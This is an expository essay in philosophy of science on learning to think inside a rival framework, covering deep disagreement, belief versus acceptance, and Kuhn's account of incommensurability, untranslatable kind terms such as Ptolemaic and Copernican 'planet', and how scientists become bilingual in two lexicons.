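# Learning to think inside a rival framework: translation, bilingualism and ideological Turing tests

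## What it means to learn a rival framework

A framework, or worldview, is a connected set of concepts, background assumptions and standards of evidence that a group uses to describe and judge a subject. Two people with different frameworks can argue for years without resolving their disagreement, because each finds the other's arguments weak or irrelevant. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, and Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, both proposed that people in this position learn the other side's framework much as they would learn a second language. How far this is possible and how it affects the learner's beliefs are open questions.

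*The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that Newton's theory of gravity was widely rejected at first because it did not explain why pieces of matter attract one another. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to explain this. Better predictions would not have answered their objection, since the two sides disagreed about what a theory of motion had to do. Kuhn thought that people on either side of such a divide always talk at least slightly at cross-purposes. Once physicists had accepted Newton's theory, they stopped treating why matter attracts as a scientific question until general relativity offered an answer.

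### Deep disagreement

Philosophers call a dispute of this kind a deep disagreement. The term comes from a 1985 paper by Robert Fogelin, who argued that ordinary argument works only when people broadly share beliefs, preferences and procedures for settling disputes. The less they share, the less effective argument becomes, and Fogelin thought that reasons could not settle a dispute where this common background is missing. He meant clashes over underlying principles, which can persist even when both parties reason carefully, rather than cases in which somebody is "dense or pig-headed". His examples were abortion and quotas in affirmative action.

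The age of the Earth is a plainer case. *Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a young-earth creationist and a scientist who start with that question and soon find that they also disagree about human origins, the reliability of carbon dating and whether scientific institutions deserve trust. Each reason one of them offers becomes another point of dispute, so both keep the views they started with. *Belief beyond reason* lists this persistence among the general marks of deep disagreement.

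Philosophers agree less about what the parties lack. Arroyo (2024) sorts the answers into three groups. Some philosophers say that the parties have little common ground. Others, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, say that they have different "hinge commitments", convictions so basic that people reason from them and do not normally question them. Still others say that the parties do not share fundamental principles about what supports what. Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, traces the disagreement to the concepts people reason with, such as "evidence" and "fairness".

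Wee's main scientific example is vaccine-scepticism. Some parents report that their child first showed signs of autism shortly after a vaccination. An inexperienced researcher might find such reports unsettling, but she accepts correction from more experienced colleagues. The sceptic treats the reports as the standard example of good evidence. If the statistics show no difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated children, she concludes that they have missed something, such as an unknown biological factor, under-reported symptoms or perhaps a cover-up. Two scientists may disagree sharply over how much weight individual cases deserve against randomised trials, but they can still argue in the ordinary way because both accept both kinds of evidence. The sceptic excludes statistical evidence about vaccines, and Wee regards this exclusion as the sign that a disagreement is deep.

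Philosophers disagree about whether such disputes lie beyond reason. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, saw "no cause for alarm", and *Rationally irresolvable disagreement* counts Feldman and Matheson among the later philosophers who reject Fogelin's conclusion, with Adams, Lynch and Aikin on the other side. Fogelin's position also raises a puzzle, because if two people share no standards at all, it is hard to see what they are disagreeing about. Wee answers that the sceptic and the scientist still share a subject, because a good scientist with nothing else to go on would take the parents' reports seriously too. On Wee's account, people can therefore change their minds for reasons, but slowly, and mostly through experience that shows them something their concepts had left out. A policymaker who thinks of fairness as equal opportunity might come to accept quotas after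 a long study of historical oppression and time spent with its victims, which is more like learning a language than losing an argument.

### Four levels of contact

Suppose the scientist decides to learn how the sceptic thinks. She can begin by reporting the sceptic's conclusion, that the vaccine causes autism in some children, which takes almost no understanding. Reproducing the sceptic's arguments takes more, because she has to know about the timing of the symptoms, the suspected gaps in the statistics and the reasons for distrusting the people who compile them, but a good memory is enough for that too.

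Making new judgments within the framework is harder, because memorised arguments may not cover new cases. Suppose a large trial finds a new blood-pressure drug safe. If the scientist has only memorised the sceptic's arguments, she will probably predict that the sceptic will reject the trial because it rests on statistics. Wee points out that the sceptic may well accept standard scientific evidence about other technologies, so this prediction could easily be wrong. To predict correctly, the scientist needs a feel for what matters to the sceptic, such as whether anyone has reported a striking case and how directly the harm seemed to follow the treatment. A person is fluent in a framework when she can produce new judgments and arguments that its holders accept as their own. An ideological Turing test checks for this by having her argue for a view she rejects. Kuhn meant something similar by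 becoming bilingual.

Believing the framework is not the final stage of learning it, since people often believe a framework without being fluent in it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill complained of people who hold a creed without doubting it and could not answer even a superficial objection. A convinced sceptic might explain scepticism less well than the scientist does.

### Believing and accepting

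It may seem that nobody could reason fluently within a framework without coming to believe it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* describes belief partly by its effects: someone who believes that it is raining tends to act accordingly and to take the rain for granted when deciding what to do. The scientist who reasons within the sceptic's framework relies on the sceptic's premises in much the same way, at least temporarily.

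L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher, offered a way to separate the two in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Belief, in his sense, is a passive feeling that something is so. It comes in degrees, and people cannot summon it at will. Acceptance is a policy of taking something as given, which a person can choose. Cohen asks, for example, whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they accept. If the judge has excluded a confession, a juror may feel nearly certain that the defendant is guilty and still accept, for the purpose of the verdict, that the prosecution has not proved it. Unlike belief, acceptance obliges a person to accept whatever she sees to follow from the claims she has accepted. A learner who accepts a rival's premises in this sense has to follow them even to conclusions she finds absurd, while her own beliefs stay the same. Alston's *Belief,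 Acceptance, and Religious Faith* later used a version of the distinction to analyse the state of mind of a person of faith.

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen drew a related distinction between believing a scientific theory and accepting it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* sets out in detail. Believing a theory means thinking it is true, while accepting it means believing only that it is right about everything observable and committing to work within it. Someone who accepts a theory tries to explain new phenomena in its terms, betting that it can account for them. A physicist who accepts a theory of electrons in this sense may remain undecided about whether electrons exist, which makes her what van Fraassen calls a "scientific agnostic". Her colleagues might never notice, because she uses the theory to explain results and answer questions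 with as much authority as they do. A 2020 survey by Beebe and Dellsén suggests that scientists' attitudes are largely in line with van Fraassen's account.

So a person can make new judgments within a framework without believing it, and some people may do so for a living. But van Fraassen's account of acceptance only loosely fits the case of a rival framework, because his agnostic believes that the theory gets the observable facts right and has committed her research to it. The scientist studying the sceptic does neither. Cohen's version suits her better, since he treats acceptance as a policy, which need last only as long as its purpose. Some philosophers deny that acceptance and belief are distinct, because they see nothing left for belief to add if a person reasons, speaks and explains from a theory all day long. The scientist can reply that her acceptance has limits, since she will still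 vaccinate her own children.

Wee argues that people cannot go "concept-shopping", because concepts belong to the practices and experiences of a community. The scientist can grant the sceptic a premise in a moment, but she cannot simply decide to see a case as the sceptic sees it. She will probably need practice and the company of sceptics.

### Four outcomes

An invented case helps distinguish the possible results of learning a rival framework. Ana is a hydrologist, and Ben's family has fished the same river for three generations. They disagree about whether a planned dam will ruin the fishery within twenty years. Ana puts the probability at 10%, and Ben puts it at 60%. Ana trusts measured flows and fish counts, while Ben trusts what the older fishermen remember of an earlier dam upstream. Ana then spends a season learning to think about the river as Ben does.

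| Ana's estimate afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 60% | Conversion: she now holds Ben's view as her own |
| 30% | Partial convergence: she has moved towards Ben and stopped short |
| 5% | Hardening: she is further from Ben than before |
| 10%, and she predicts Ben's answers correctly | Principled disagreement: she understands his view and can say where she parts from it |

We can't identify the outcome from Ana's estimate alone. She would also still say 10% if she had learned nothing, so we can tell whether she understands Ben's framework only from how well she predicts his answers to new questions. Principled disagreement in the full sense also requires Ben to be able to predict Ana's answers. An estimate of 60% is ambiguous too, because Ana may have come to judge the river as Ben does, or she may have seen a new fish count and changed her estimate by her own standards. Percentages can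 also mislead near 0% and 100%. The fall from 10% to 5% looks small beside the rise to 30%, but it cuts Ana's odds roughly in half, from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 19. The rise to 30% multiplies them by about four.

None of these outcomes is good in itself. If the dam is harmless, Ana's conversion is a mistake. If Ben learns Ana's framework during the same season and both convert, they end up as far apart as they started, with the numbers swapped.

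### What understanding might do

Mill made the classic case for learning the other side. He argued that on any subject where people can differ, the truth depends on a balance between two sets of reasons. Mathematics is the exception, because all the argument is on one side. Even in the natural sciences, the same facts have some rival explanation, such as an Earth-centred astronomy, or a chemistry in which burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston rather than combine with oxygen. A person who cannot say why the rival fails does not understand the grounds for the accepted theory. In morals and politics, Mill thought, three-quarters of the argument for any disputed opinion consists of dispelling the appearances that favour a different one. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote, and he concluded that the rational course for such a person would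 be to suspend judgment.

Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and "defend them in earnest", rather than from their own teachers, who state the arguments in their own way and attach refutations. People should also enter the "mental position" of someone who thinks differently. He would settle for an imagined opponent only if no real one existed. This comes close to asking for fluency in the rival view. But Mill assumed that a listener who had felt the force of both cases could then weigh them, and the parties to a deep disagreement do not share a standard for doing so.

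One might therefore expect people who come to understand a rival view to be converted to it. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) restates Mill's first two reasons for hearing opponents, which are that the opposing view may be right and that it may contain a part of the truth that the dominant view lacks. If Ana was confident mainly because she had met Ben's view only in weak summaries, hearing the strongest case for it ought to move her. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so it gives grounds to expect movement but not to predict which side will gain.

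Understanding might also harden people. Aikin and Talisse, in *Deep Disagreements*, describe how the lack of shared ground for argument encourages people to regard their opponents with bemusement, and perhaps with ridicule, contempt or hatred. Almagro argues similarly about vaccine safety, where parties who judge by different standards of evidence recognise different facts, support different policies and come to disdain each other. Both accounts, though, concern people who have noticed the gap between frameworks, which falls short of learning to think inside the rival one. Mill gives a closer example. He wrote that the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them, and he thought this could make a clever advocate but never a liberal mind. Hardening need not be a fault. Ana may learn Ben's reasoning thoroughly and find it weaker than she had feared, in which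 case 5% is a reasonable place to end up.

Understanding may instead clarify the dispute and leave beliefs largely unchanged. Mill's third reason was that engaging even with a wholly mistaken view deepens a person's grasp of her own. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* proposes that software presenting users with opposing moral views should leave them clearer about their own values, whether or not they agree with anyone. Such clarity can also reveal that people disagree about something they didn't expect. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found that opposing experts on AI risk, who seem to talk past each other, rarely disagree about current facts. Ana and Ben might likewise accept every fish count on record, but discover that they disagree about whether an old man's memory of the last dam is evidence about the next one.

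## Why some scientific vocabularies cannot be translated into each other

Ana and Ben mean the same things by most of their words. Both know what a fish count is, but they disagree about how much it proves. But Kuhn thought that in some scientific disputes, the two sides use many of the same words to sort the world into different kinds, so some statements on one side have no equivalent on the other. He called the theories in such disputes incommensurable, and he worked on the idea until his death in 1996.

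According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn was a graduate student in the 1940s when he came across passages in Aristotle's physics that looked like nonsense, but he could not believe that Aristotle had written nonsense. Part of the trouble was the word translated as "motion". Modern readers take it to mean change of place. As Kuhn explains in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Aristotle used it for any change from one end point to another, including both the growth of a plant and the fall of a stone. Once Kuhn read the word this way, the passages began to make sense.

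Max Planck is a subtler case because the physicist's vocabulary looks modern. His early papers on radiation refer to an "energy element" hν, where ν is a frequency and h is a constant. Physicists later used hν for the energy quantum, an indivisible packet of energy. Kuhn concluded that before 1907 Planck meant only a mental division of a continuous range of energies, and that a physical system could have any energy in that range. On this reading, someone who substitutes "quantum" gets the formula right but attributes to Planck a claim he was not making.

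### Words that change together

Kuhn uses the term "lexicon" for the structured vocabulary that a community shares. In his view, words rarely have meaning on their own. Knowing a word means knowing how to use it with related words, and when the use of one changes, the use of the others normally changes too.

Kuhn's example from chemistry shows how far such a change can spread. In 1750 chemists still drew the main divisions between chemical species roughly where we now divide solids, liquids and gases. They considered water an elementary body, and being liquid was part of what made it water. During the 1780s they came to accept that one substance could exist in all three states. Kuhn thought no workable chemistry could have made this change for water alone, because if ice, water and steam are the same substance, being liquid can't distinguish a chemical species anywhere else either.

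A word with neighbours of this sort is hard to translate, at least in Kuhn's strict sense. Translation in this sense replaces the words of one language with words or phrases of another and keeps the truth value of each statement. The receiving language must already exist, and the translator may not change what its words mean. Interpretation means working out how an unfamiliar vocabulary is used, and it can succeed where translation fails. Professional translators do some of both.

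Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, takes an example from the linguist John Lyons. French has no general word for "mat". A French speaker says *tapis*, *paillasson* or *carpette*, depending on the floor covering. Each scene in which the cat sat on the mat has a correct French description, but no single French sentence fits all of those scenes and no others.

### A narrower claim than in 1962

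Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) had used "incommensurable" much more broadly. The term covered disagreement about which problems a theory must solve and what counts as a solution, such as the quarrel over whether Newton had to explain attraction. It also covered changes in the meaning of words, and even differences in what scientists see. For example, an Aristotelian saw a weight swinging on a string as a body whose fall was constrained, while a Newtonian saw it as a pendulum. Many readers took Kuhn to be saying that rival scientists could not communicate and that choosing between their theories was irrational.

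Kuhn later decided that he had overextended the idea of incommensurability. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he recalled that he and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had both claimed in 1962 that when two theories are incommensurable, some terms of one cannot be defined in the vocabulary of the other. He now limited the idea to this claim. *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name* (McDonough, 2003) quotes his new definition: two theories are incommensurable if there is no language, "neutral or otherwise", into which both can be translated without residue or loss.

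The failure is also local, because most words keep their meanings when a theory changes, and the two sides can use them to discuss the few that do not. Kuhn maintained that he had always meant this. The philosopher Howard Sankey finds little sign of it in the 1962 book, but McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, replies that the book's examples make sense only if read this way.

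The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it explains fewer disputes. Two scientists can agree on every definition and still weigh accuracy against simplicity differently. Philosophers now discuss this separately, as methodological incommensurability. The quarrel between Wee's vaccine-sceptic and the scientist looks more like a difference of this kind than a failure of translation, though it would count as both if Wee is right that they have different concepts of evidence.

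### The no-overlap principle

By 1990 Kuhn had traced translation failures to one class of words, which he called kind terms. These sort things into categories about which people expect generalizations to hold. In English most of them can follow "a" or "an", as "planet" and "acid" do. Under his no-overlap principle, two kind terms may share members only if one kind includes the other. Dogs and mammals can overlap because all dogs are mammals, but no dog is also a cat, and no gold ring is also a silver one.

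Suppose that zoologists have always assumed that mammals bear live young, and then they find the platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its offspring. They have to redesign part of their taxonomy, not just add a new word to it. Kuhn notes that if they then call the platypus a mammal, what it is to be a mammal has changed.

Kuhn's reason for the principle is that kind terms carry expectations. Someone who hears that an animal is a cat expects its pupils to narrow to slits in bright light, and someone who hears that it is a dog expects them to stay round. An animal that was both would have to meet both expectations. In a 1993 essay quoted by McDowell, Kuhn wrote that anything in the region where two kinds overlap "would be subject to two incompatible natural laws". People could save the generalizations by treating the animal as an exception, but if they did this often, they could no longer learn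 much about a thing from its kind.

### Two sets of planets

Kuhn's standard case is the word "planet" before and after Copernicus. Ptolemy's astronomy puts the Earth at the centre, and its planets are the bodies that wander against the background of the fixed stars. With the bodies known at the time, the two kinds are these:

Ptolemaic planets = {Sun, Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn}

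Copernican planets = {Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn}

The sets share five members. The Sun and the Moon belong only to the Ptolemaic set and the Earth only to the Copernican one, so neither set includes the other. This is the arrangement that the no-overlap principle forbids. The neighbouring words have moved as well:

| Body | In Ptolemy's lexicon | In Copernicus's lexicon |
|---|---|---|
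| Sun | planet | star |
| Moon | planet | satellite |
| Earth | not a planet | planet |
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | planet | planet |

If a Ptolemaic astronomer reads the Copernican statement "planets travel around the Sun" using his own category of planet, which includes the Sun, he will take it to imply that the Sun travels around itself. He will think it absurd, although the Copernican meant something merely controversial.

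He might try a list instead. "Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn travel around the Sun" uses only names he understands, and he can say that he thinks it false. But a list isn't a generalization about a kind. When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, the Copernican statement applied to it as soon as astronomers recognised it as a planet, while the list of six did not include it. The same problem arises for a French speaker who offers "*tapis* or *paillasson* or *carpette*" for "mat".

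Suppose the Ptolemaic astronomer adopts the Copernican kind "planet" under a new name and keeps his old kind. Mars now belongs to both, so he should expect it to circle the Earth as a planet in the old sense and the Sun as a planet in the new sense. He cannot keep using both words to form expectations about Mars, but he can use one for astronomy and reserve the other for reporting what other people think, which is roughly what historians of science do. Kuhn calls someone who has learned to keep two lexicons apart in this way a bilingual.

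### Describing what one cannot translate

An obvious objection is that the last few paragraphs have explained Ptolemy's concept in modern English. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued more generally that anyone who describes a supposedly untranslatable scheme in our language has shown that our language can express it. Fuller's *Kuhn and the Mystery of Constituting Thought, Word and Deed* connects this argument with a deeper objection in Davidson's 1973 presidential address, "The Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme". Davidson denied that theory can be neatly separated from the data it is supposed to organise, and without that separation there are no rival schemes to compare.

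*Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* (Sankey, 1991) answers the charge of paradox by distinguishing a theory's special vocabulary from the ordinary language around it. English can contain the vocabularies of both the oxygen theory and the phlogiston theory, so a historian can use it to discuss both and to argue that neither can be translated into the other. Describing how a word works is different from supplying a replacement for it. A reader can learn from the sets above which bodies Ptolemy called planets, but she still has no modern kind term with the same members.

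Davidson's defenders may reply that English can always take in a new word. Sankey agrees but thinks this is trivial, since anything can be translated into a language that people may extend without limit. Kuhn's claim concerns vocabularies as they stand, which makes it true but much less startling than it sounded in 1962. Kuhn answered Davidson's deeper complaint by saying that a conceptual scheme, in his sense, is a way of sorting things that a creature must have before it can form beliefs, rather than a set of beliefs. He supposed that some animals have one too. This answers Davidson only if sorting can be separated from believing, and the Copernican category of planet casts some doubt on that, since it came with the belief that the Earth moves.

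Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, raised a related objection. He thought it "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo's notions are incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. If we could not translate the speech of past scientists, he argued, we could regard them only as animals producing responses to stimuli. Kuhn and Feyerabend both answered that people can learn a language without translating it, as every child does. Sankey distinguishes translation, which relates two languages and fails if one lacks the resources, from understanding, which relates a person to a language. The limits of a person's first language therefore need not limit what she can learn. This reply seems to meet Putnam's objection, though it leaves open how the learning works.

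### Comparing theories by what they refer to

Putnam's second objection relies on reference instead of meaning. On the causal theory of reference, which he helped to develop, people fix what a word refers to by applying it to samples. The word then covers whatever is of the same kind as the samples, even if people are quite wrong about what that kind is. Putnam concluded that "water" referred to H2O in 1750 just as it did in 1950, although nobody in 1750 knew water's chemical composition. If reference stays fixed while theories change, old and new theories are about the same things, and the failure to translate between them hardly matters.

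Kuhn thought that the causal theory of reference worked well for "gold". People in most cultures had a word for gold and applied it to much the same samples, and modern chemists can pick out nearly all of them as the element with atomic number 79. "Water" is harder because H2O includes ice and steam, which chemists in 1750 did not count as water. A modern chemist can match the old usage with "liquid H2O", but the reference then depends on two properties, and the theory gives no reason for stopping at two. In a passage that McDowell quotes, Kuhn argued that the causal theory can very persuasively trace Mars, Venus and the Moon through the Copernican revolution, because each is a single body with a name, but cannot trace the kind "planet", whose members changed.

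Philip Kitcher, a former student of Kuhn's, proposed that a word that doesn't always refer to the same thing can still be translated if the translator takes each use separately. For example, Joseph Priestley, who accepted the phlogiston theory, wrote of "dephlogisticated air", the gas that his rival Antoine Lavoisier called oxygen. A modern chemist can translate the term as "oxygen" where Priestley reports what the gas did in a vessel. When he says that a burning body gives off phlogiston, the chemist can say that "phlogiston" refers to nothing, or find another phrase for whatever he was observing.

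Kuhn, in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, objected that Kitcher treats preserving reference as the only test of a translation. The example suggests that a translation may preserve reference and still lose an explanation. The name "dephlogisticated air" implies that things burn well in this air because it has been emptied of phlogiston and can take up more. Replacing the name with "oxygen" removes this connection, and readers may wonder why Priestley expected what he did. Kitcher's method lets a chemist check Priestley's results, but it would not help her much to predict what he would say about a new experiment.

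Sankey himself accepts Kuhn's claim that translation fails, but denies that much follows from it. He has argued elsewhere that the phlogiston vocabulary cannot be translated into that of the oxygen theory. Two theories can still be compared, he says, if their terms refer to some of the same things, because their claims about those things can then agree or conflict. The example of the planets supports him, since both astronomers can name Venus and point to it. Galileo's observation in 1610 that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as the Moon does, counted against Ptolemy's arrangement whatever anyone meant by "planet".

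Kuhn thought that rival theories could be compared. He held that evidence works in the ordinary way wherever two lexicons match, which they do over most of their range. He also insisted that good reasons, based largely on observation, explain why one theory outlives another. He denied only that scientists can state two incommensurable beliefs in one language and check both against the same observations. This denial looks too strong for particular bodies such as Venus. It is more plausible for generalizations about a kind, and for words like "phlogiston" that may refer to nothing, where comparing beliefs by what their words refer to is of little help.

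A change in what a word refers to is also not enough to establish Kuhn's conclusion. In *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, Mizrahi points out that two theories can use the same kind term for different things without being incommensurable, and argues that episodes from the history of science count against the thesis. Better detection of impurities can change what belongs to a kind, as it did with gold, and people can follow that change without learning a second lexicon. Whether two theories are incommensurable therefore has to be settled case by case.

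### Kinds that overlap in working science

A more direct test of the no-overlap principle is whether the kinds scientists use obey it. Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher, took Kuhn to mean that scientific kinds form trees. Each tree has one most general kind at the top, and every other kind in the tree falls under it. For any two kinds, either one contains the other or they share no members. Linnaeus's classification of living things into species, genera and higher groups has this form.

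Many scientific categories overlap without either one containing the other. Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, gives the example of parasites and insects. A flea is both, a tapeworm is a parasite but not an insect, and a housefly is an insect but not a parasite. McDonough finds the same pattern in the periodic table, where elements are grouped both as metals, semimetals and nonmetals and by column into families. Bismuth and nitrogen belong to the same family, but bismuth is a metal and nitrogen is not, and most metals belong to other families. Acids also cut across strong and weak electrolytes, and mammals cut across carnivores. McDonough thinks such cases are the norm in science.

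Hacking had noticed one counterexample himself. "Poison" overlaps both "mineral" and "vegetable" without including either, since arsenic is a poisonous mineral and hemlock a poisonous vegetable. He replied that poisons are not a "real kind" in John Stuart Mill's sense, meaning a kind about which there is practically no end of things to discover. This reply fails because it does not apply to the other counterexamples. Chemists have found at least as much to learn about metals as about any kind on a Linnaean tree. McDonough also argues that chemists would hardly stop regarding strong electrolytes as a scientific kind if they one day knew everything about them.

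Research in psychology does not solve the problem either. The psychologist Frank Keil found that young children almost never break a rule against overlap as they learn words, and he took the rule to be a constraint on human thought. But Khalidi observes that Keil's rule concerns which descriptions make sense for a thing, not which are true of it. Calling a snowball red makes sense, even though it would be false. "Red" and "round" can therefore satisfy Keil's rule and still overlap, since some balls are both.

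McDonough responds by dropping the ban on overlapping kinds within a single science and keeping it between rivals. A chemist may then let metals cut across the families of elements, but the Ptolemaic and Copernican planets remain incompatible because the kinds of one astronomy cut across those of the other. This saves Kuhn's best example, but two sciences can also overlap without being rivals. Toxicologists group arsenic with hemlock and botanists do not, yet neither has to give up their classification. Someone could limit the ban to competing theories, but would then need a way other than overlap to tell which theories compete.

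Kuhn's own reason for the principle suggests a better repair. He objected to overlap because it would place one thing under two incompatible laws. A flea can be both a parasite and an insect because what biologists expect of a parasite (that it feeds on a host) fits with what they expect of an insect (that it has six legs). Mars, however, cannot circle both the Earth and the Sun in the way that the two astronomies require. Overlap is therefore a problem only when the generalizations about the two kinds conflict.

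Hacking's later work supports the same view. In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) gave up the idea that natural kinds form a definite class and followed the philosopher Nelson Goodman in speaking of kinds relevant to some purpose. Kinds that serve different purposes can cut across each other freely. But the two astronomers wanted the word "planet" for the same purpose, to predict and explain how the heavenly bodies move.

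## How a second scientific language is learned

A Ptolemaic astronomer has no equivalent for the Copernican word "planet", but he can learn to use it as Copernicans do. Kuhn wrote more generally in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another, given enough imagination and effort. To do so she has to learn the other language, and she may still be unable to translate it into her own.

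Kuhn contrasted this claim with the work of the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who has to work out an unknown people's language from what they say and do. He argued that many different translation manuals would fit the evidence equally well. Kuhn replied that the same arguments could just as easily show that no manual fits. He also thought Quine had misdescribed the linguist, who is learning a language and, if he succeeds, becomes bilingual. For Kuhn, whether the linguist can then write a manual is a separate question. *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* (Kindi, 2017) quotes Quine's remark that it makes "no real difference" if the linguist becomes bilingual, since he still has to translate.

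### Learning "force", "mass" and "weight"

Kuhn's main example of such learning is a student of Newtonian mechanics. Before she starts, she needs enough vocabulary to talk about objects and their positions in space and time, and to describe velocities and accelerations mathematically. She must also understand the idea of a quantity whose value for a whole body is the sum of its values for the parts.

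Definitions play almost no role in what follows. A teacher who already uses the new words shows the student situations to which they apply, or describes such situations in words she knows. For "force", these include a person straining to push something, a stretched spring and a heavy body. One example is rarely enough, and she also needs similar-looking cases to which the word does not apply. Motion is the hardest part, because she has to give up an intuition that Kuhn attributes to children and Aristotelians alike:

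| Motion | Aristotelian | Newtonian |
|---|---|---|
| A thrown stone | forced | forced |
| A falling stone | force-free | forced |
| A spinning top | force-free | forced |
| Steady motion in a straight line | forced | force-free |

Teachers can't easily show a student force-free motion, since it occurs perfectly only in interplanetary space. Kuhn still remembered a lecturer sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass to demonstrate it. Most students learn it from Newton's first law, under which a body with no external force acting on it keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed.

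The student therefore meets a law of nature while she is still learning one of the words in it. The same thing happens when she learns to measure force with a spring balance. She needs Hooke's law, which says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, and Newton's third law, which says that the spring pulls on the weight as hard as the weight pulls on the spring. From these laws she learns both how to use the word "force" and how forces behave.

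### Two routes to the same words

Students also learn "mass" and "weight" together with laws, but teachers can introduce the laws in different orders. Suppose a teacher starts with Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration. A student pulls body A with a force of 6 units, and it accelerates at 3 units. The same pull accelerates body B at 2 units. By the second law, A has a mass of 2 and B a mass of 3. The student then hangs both bodies from a spring balance and finds that the Earth pulls B one and a half times as hard as it pulls A. This student learns from an experiment that gravity acts in proportion to mass.

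Another teacher starts with the law of gravity, presenting it as a fact that bodies attract each other in proportion to the mass of each. His student first hangs A and B from the balance and concludes from the readings that their masses are in the ratio 2 to 3. She then pulls each body with the same force, measures the accelerations and discovers the second law.

Both students come to use the words in the same way. They agree that weight is a gravitational pull, which would be smaller on the Moon, and that mass would be the same there. Kuhn compares such people to users of two maps with different grids, who give different coordinates for Chicago but locate the same city. The students differ only about which law they learned with the words and which one they discovered. In practice, most students learn by a mixture of routes, and the difference rarely comes up.

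The route by which a physicist learned Newton's theory could matter if the theory ran into trouble. Kuhn imagines astronomers finding that the point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth moves in a way the theory does not predict. A physicist who had learned only by the first route could consider changing the law of gravity, but her use of "mass" would commit her to the second law of motion. A physicist who had learned only by the second route could consider changing the second law of motion, but would be committed to the law of gravity. If both laws had to change together, neither physicist could describe the result without changing what the words meant, as physicists did when they moved to Einstein's theory. So a learner who agrees with native speakers about every ordinary case may still disagree with some of them when something unexpected happens.

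### Beliefs that come with the words

A student who learns the words in this way also acquires beliefs about the world, and Kuhn thought the two were inseparable. He remarked that even a neurosurgeon who implanted the vocabulary would have to implant memory traces of the examples along with it. He also held that nobody can consistently say in Newtonian terms that the second law and the law of gravity are both false, because the meanings of "force" and "mass" depend on those laws.

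This doesn't show that every learner has to endorse the laws. A schoolchild probably will, since she has no other developed vocabulary for the subject, but someone learning a rival's language already has one. That learner must know that Newtonians call a falling stone's motion forced, and which laws they would be reluctant to give up, but she can know all this and still think the Newtonians are mistaken. Physicists who have learned relativity still calculate in Newton's terms without believing that his laws are exactly true. In Cohen's sense, they accept the laws for a purpose. To say that both laws are false, they have to use another vocabulary.

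Kuhn's account of learning from examples also applies to learners who don't believe the theory they are studying. He thought that a description could usually replace a demonstration, because the student can picture the situation and respond to it much as if she had seen it. A modern chemist can therefore learn when to say "phlogiston" by picturing the fires that its believers would have pointed to. Kuhn admitted that he himself kept talking about how the world used to be when the subject was how people had thought it was.

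### Keeping the vocabularies apart

Because of the no-overlap principle, a bilingual has to reserve one of her vocabularies for special purposes, as historians of science do. Kuhn compares the reserved words to "grue", a colour term that philosophers invented for a puzzle about induction. On one common definition, a thing is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not. Philosophers use the word correctly when they discuss the puzzle, but nobody uses it to predict the colour of the next emerald.

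Kuhn adds that everyone in a conversation must always know which vocabulary is in use. A historian explaining Ptolemy can correctly say that the Moon is a planet, but the same sentence would be a mistake in a lecture on modern astronomy. The bilingual also has to move between the theories to compare them because, as McDowell explains, she can't apply both at once. This takes some discipline, and research on bicultural people gives some idea of how well people can do it.

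### Translating and going native

Kuhn had given a different account in his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He advised scientists who found they were talking past each other to treat the other side as a different language community and "become translators". He used "translation" loosely, to cover much of what he later called interpretation. Kindi points out that Kuhn first offered translation as a remedy for incommensurability and later defined incommensurability as the failure of translation.

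The postscript describes a fairly practical procedure in which the two sides first look for words that cause no trouble within either group but repeatedly cause trouble between them. They then use their shared everyday vocabulary to investigate these words, each trying to find out what the other would see and say in situations where the two would respond differently. If they can stop putting strange answers down to error or madness, they may in time predict each other very well. Kuhn thought that scientists seldom continue once they have converted the other side or given up hope of doing so, and that most people find the process threatening.

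A scientist can describe a rival theory in his own language without having made it his own. For that, Kuhn says, he has to "go native", which means finding that he now thinks and works in the new language instead of translating out of it. He cannot do this by choice, however good his reasons, but at some point he notices that it has happened. Some physicists who first met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age were fully persuaded but never felt at home in the theory. Kuhn describes such a person as a foreigner whose work depends on that of the natives.

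A person can be persuaded of a theory without going native in it. Kuhn's postscript leaves little room for going native without being persuaded, because it treats going native as conversion. In his later work, however, a bilingual can think in the second language and then return to the first. The later account seems more plausible, partly because of Kuhn's own experience as a historian.

### Kuhn as a reader of Aristotle

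Newton, Volta and Bohr had puzzled Kuhn just as Aristotle and Planck had, and he learned to treat a passage that made no sense as a clue to how its author had used a few connected words. According to Kindi, learning the language of these earlier scientists also involved a conversion experience. Yet Kuhn did not adopt Aristotle's physics. He went back to modern English and explained Aristotle to modern readers.

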